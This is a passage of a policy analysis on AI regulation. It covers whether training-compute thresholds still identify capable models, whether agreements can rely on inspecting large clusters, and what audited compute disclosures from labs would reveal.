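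DeepSeek-V3 is firmer evidence that capable models can fall below a compute threshold. Even with R1's reinforcement learning added, its training compute totals only about 4×10^24 FLOP, so neither of these thresholds would have covered it.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposes the lower threshold because of its cost to smaller developers. On 30 November 2026, he said that 10^25 FLOP was about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP associated with leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Four days later, McCandlish's statement implied that the gap was less than tenfold for most of the year's Claude models, including some at the frontier. Sacks's figure could still be right for the largest models.

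The concern about smaller developers doesn't depend on that figure. Renting the chips for a 10^25 FLOP run costs roughly $9–14 million at the prices used earlier. MiniMax spent an estimated $32 million on final runs in a year, so a company of its size could cross the threshold. But Anthropic's proposal is for large developers. If the lower threshold came with a revenue test like California's, it would burden small developers much less.

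Based on its forecasts of model counts, Epoch warned that regulators would face a rapidly growing number of models unless the threshold was raised. McCandlish wants a lower threshold so that it doesn't miss capable models. A fixed threshold will cover more and more models if compute per model keeps growing as forecast, but it will also miss more and more capable ones if methods improve while ordinary runs stay the same size. Both can happen at once, because the largest runs can keep growing while smaller runs produce better models.

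### Is compute still worth counting?

The main advantage of basing a threshold on compute is that a company can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model. In a 2025 article written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, Epoch AI adds that auditors can check it afterwards and compare it across companies. The most advanced capabilities will also probably keep appearing first in models that use a lot of compute. On this view, a threshold only has to identify the models that deserve a closer look.

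The same article explains why compute is becoming a worse guide even for that:

- Operations in RL may raise capability much more than the same number in pretraining. DeepSeek's R1-Zero went from 10% to 71% on a mathematics competition during RL that took only a fifth as much compute as pretraining its base model.
- A small model can learn from a large one whose compute usually doesn't count towards the small model's total. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities but took only 3% of the teacher's training compute.
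- Many rules don't count the compute for reward models, which score a model's answers during RL.
- Software tools, such as web search or a coding environment, can make a finished model more capable without any further training.

Legislators could partly offset better pretraining methods by lowering the threshold from time to time. That wouldn't solve the other problems, because nobody knows how to weigh an operation in RL against one in pretraining. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calls training compute an imperfect proxy for risk, since some models that take a lot of compute pose little danger and some that take much less could be very dangerous.

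One alternative is to test what models can do, but that only works once a model exists. Another is to regulate companies instead of models. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommended baseline safety standards for all AI companies and a power to cap AI systems' work on designing their own successors. Such a cap would depend on how a company uses its whole fleet, so the compute behind any one released model would matter less.

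### Can an international agreement rely on watching large clusters?

Some commenters in backslashN's thread took Anthropic's statement as bad news for such agreements. They worried about covert projects on clusters too small for inspectors to notice. Plan A is especially vulnerable to such projects because it would require developers to publish improvements in methods, which a covert project could use without paying for the research.

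Nesov replies that the most dangerous capabilities may still need more compute. His reply depends on the estimate that matching Claude Fable 5.0 with the new methods would take about 10^26 FLOP. A run of that size would occupy all 81,000 H100e at Huawei's Horinger campus for about five weeks at 40% utilisation in BF16. Epoch analysed Horinger from satellite images, so inspectors would probably notice a site that large, though they couldn't tell from above what it was training.

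How long that remains true depends on how fast methods improve. If they improve 6-fold in a year, a 100-day run to match Fable 5.0 would need about 4,900 H100s instead of 29,000. If they improve 30-fold, it would need fewer than 1,000. These two rates come from the earlier example, where the only difference was how fast raw compute had grown. An error in estimating past training runs could therefore determine whether inspectors can enforce an agreement for several years or it fails in its second year.

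The disclosure weakens the case for monitoring only the largest clusters, especially if developers have to publish their methods. Nesov is right, though, that it doesn't show that small clusters are already dangerous.

### What would audited disclosures reveal?

Dean and Larsen want labs to publish breakdowns of their compute use, drawn from a log of every job on a company's chips and checked by an independent auditor. The breakdowns are meant to make it possible to slow AI development by limiting the compute used to make models more capable. Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year, but say they aren't very confident in the proposal's details.

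For anyone trying to estimate a model's size, the logs would be much more useful than the published shares.

| Unknown | Published shares | Auditor with the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the fleet | Not unless the company adds a total | Yes |
| Split between R&D and customers | Yes | Yes |
| Chip-hours spent on one model | No | Probably, if the log names the model for each job |
| Training compute in FLOP | No | Only with the number format and utilisation |
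| Parameters | No | Only if the company also provides the model's design |

Anthropic has already published some of its own compute shares. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it also says it plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams.

However, access doesn't guarantee publication. METR, which evaluates AI models, was free to publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the confidential details could help its competitors move faster.

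Secrecy of this kind matters less for enforcing a threshold, because a regulator only needs to know whether each model exceeds it. An auditor could confirm that without publishing the model's training compute, and competitors would learn little more than they did from McCandlish's statement. California removed an independent audit requirement from SB 53 before passing it, but the governor's November recommendations would make independent oversight mandatory.
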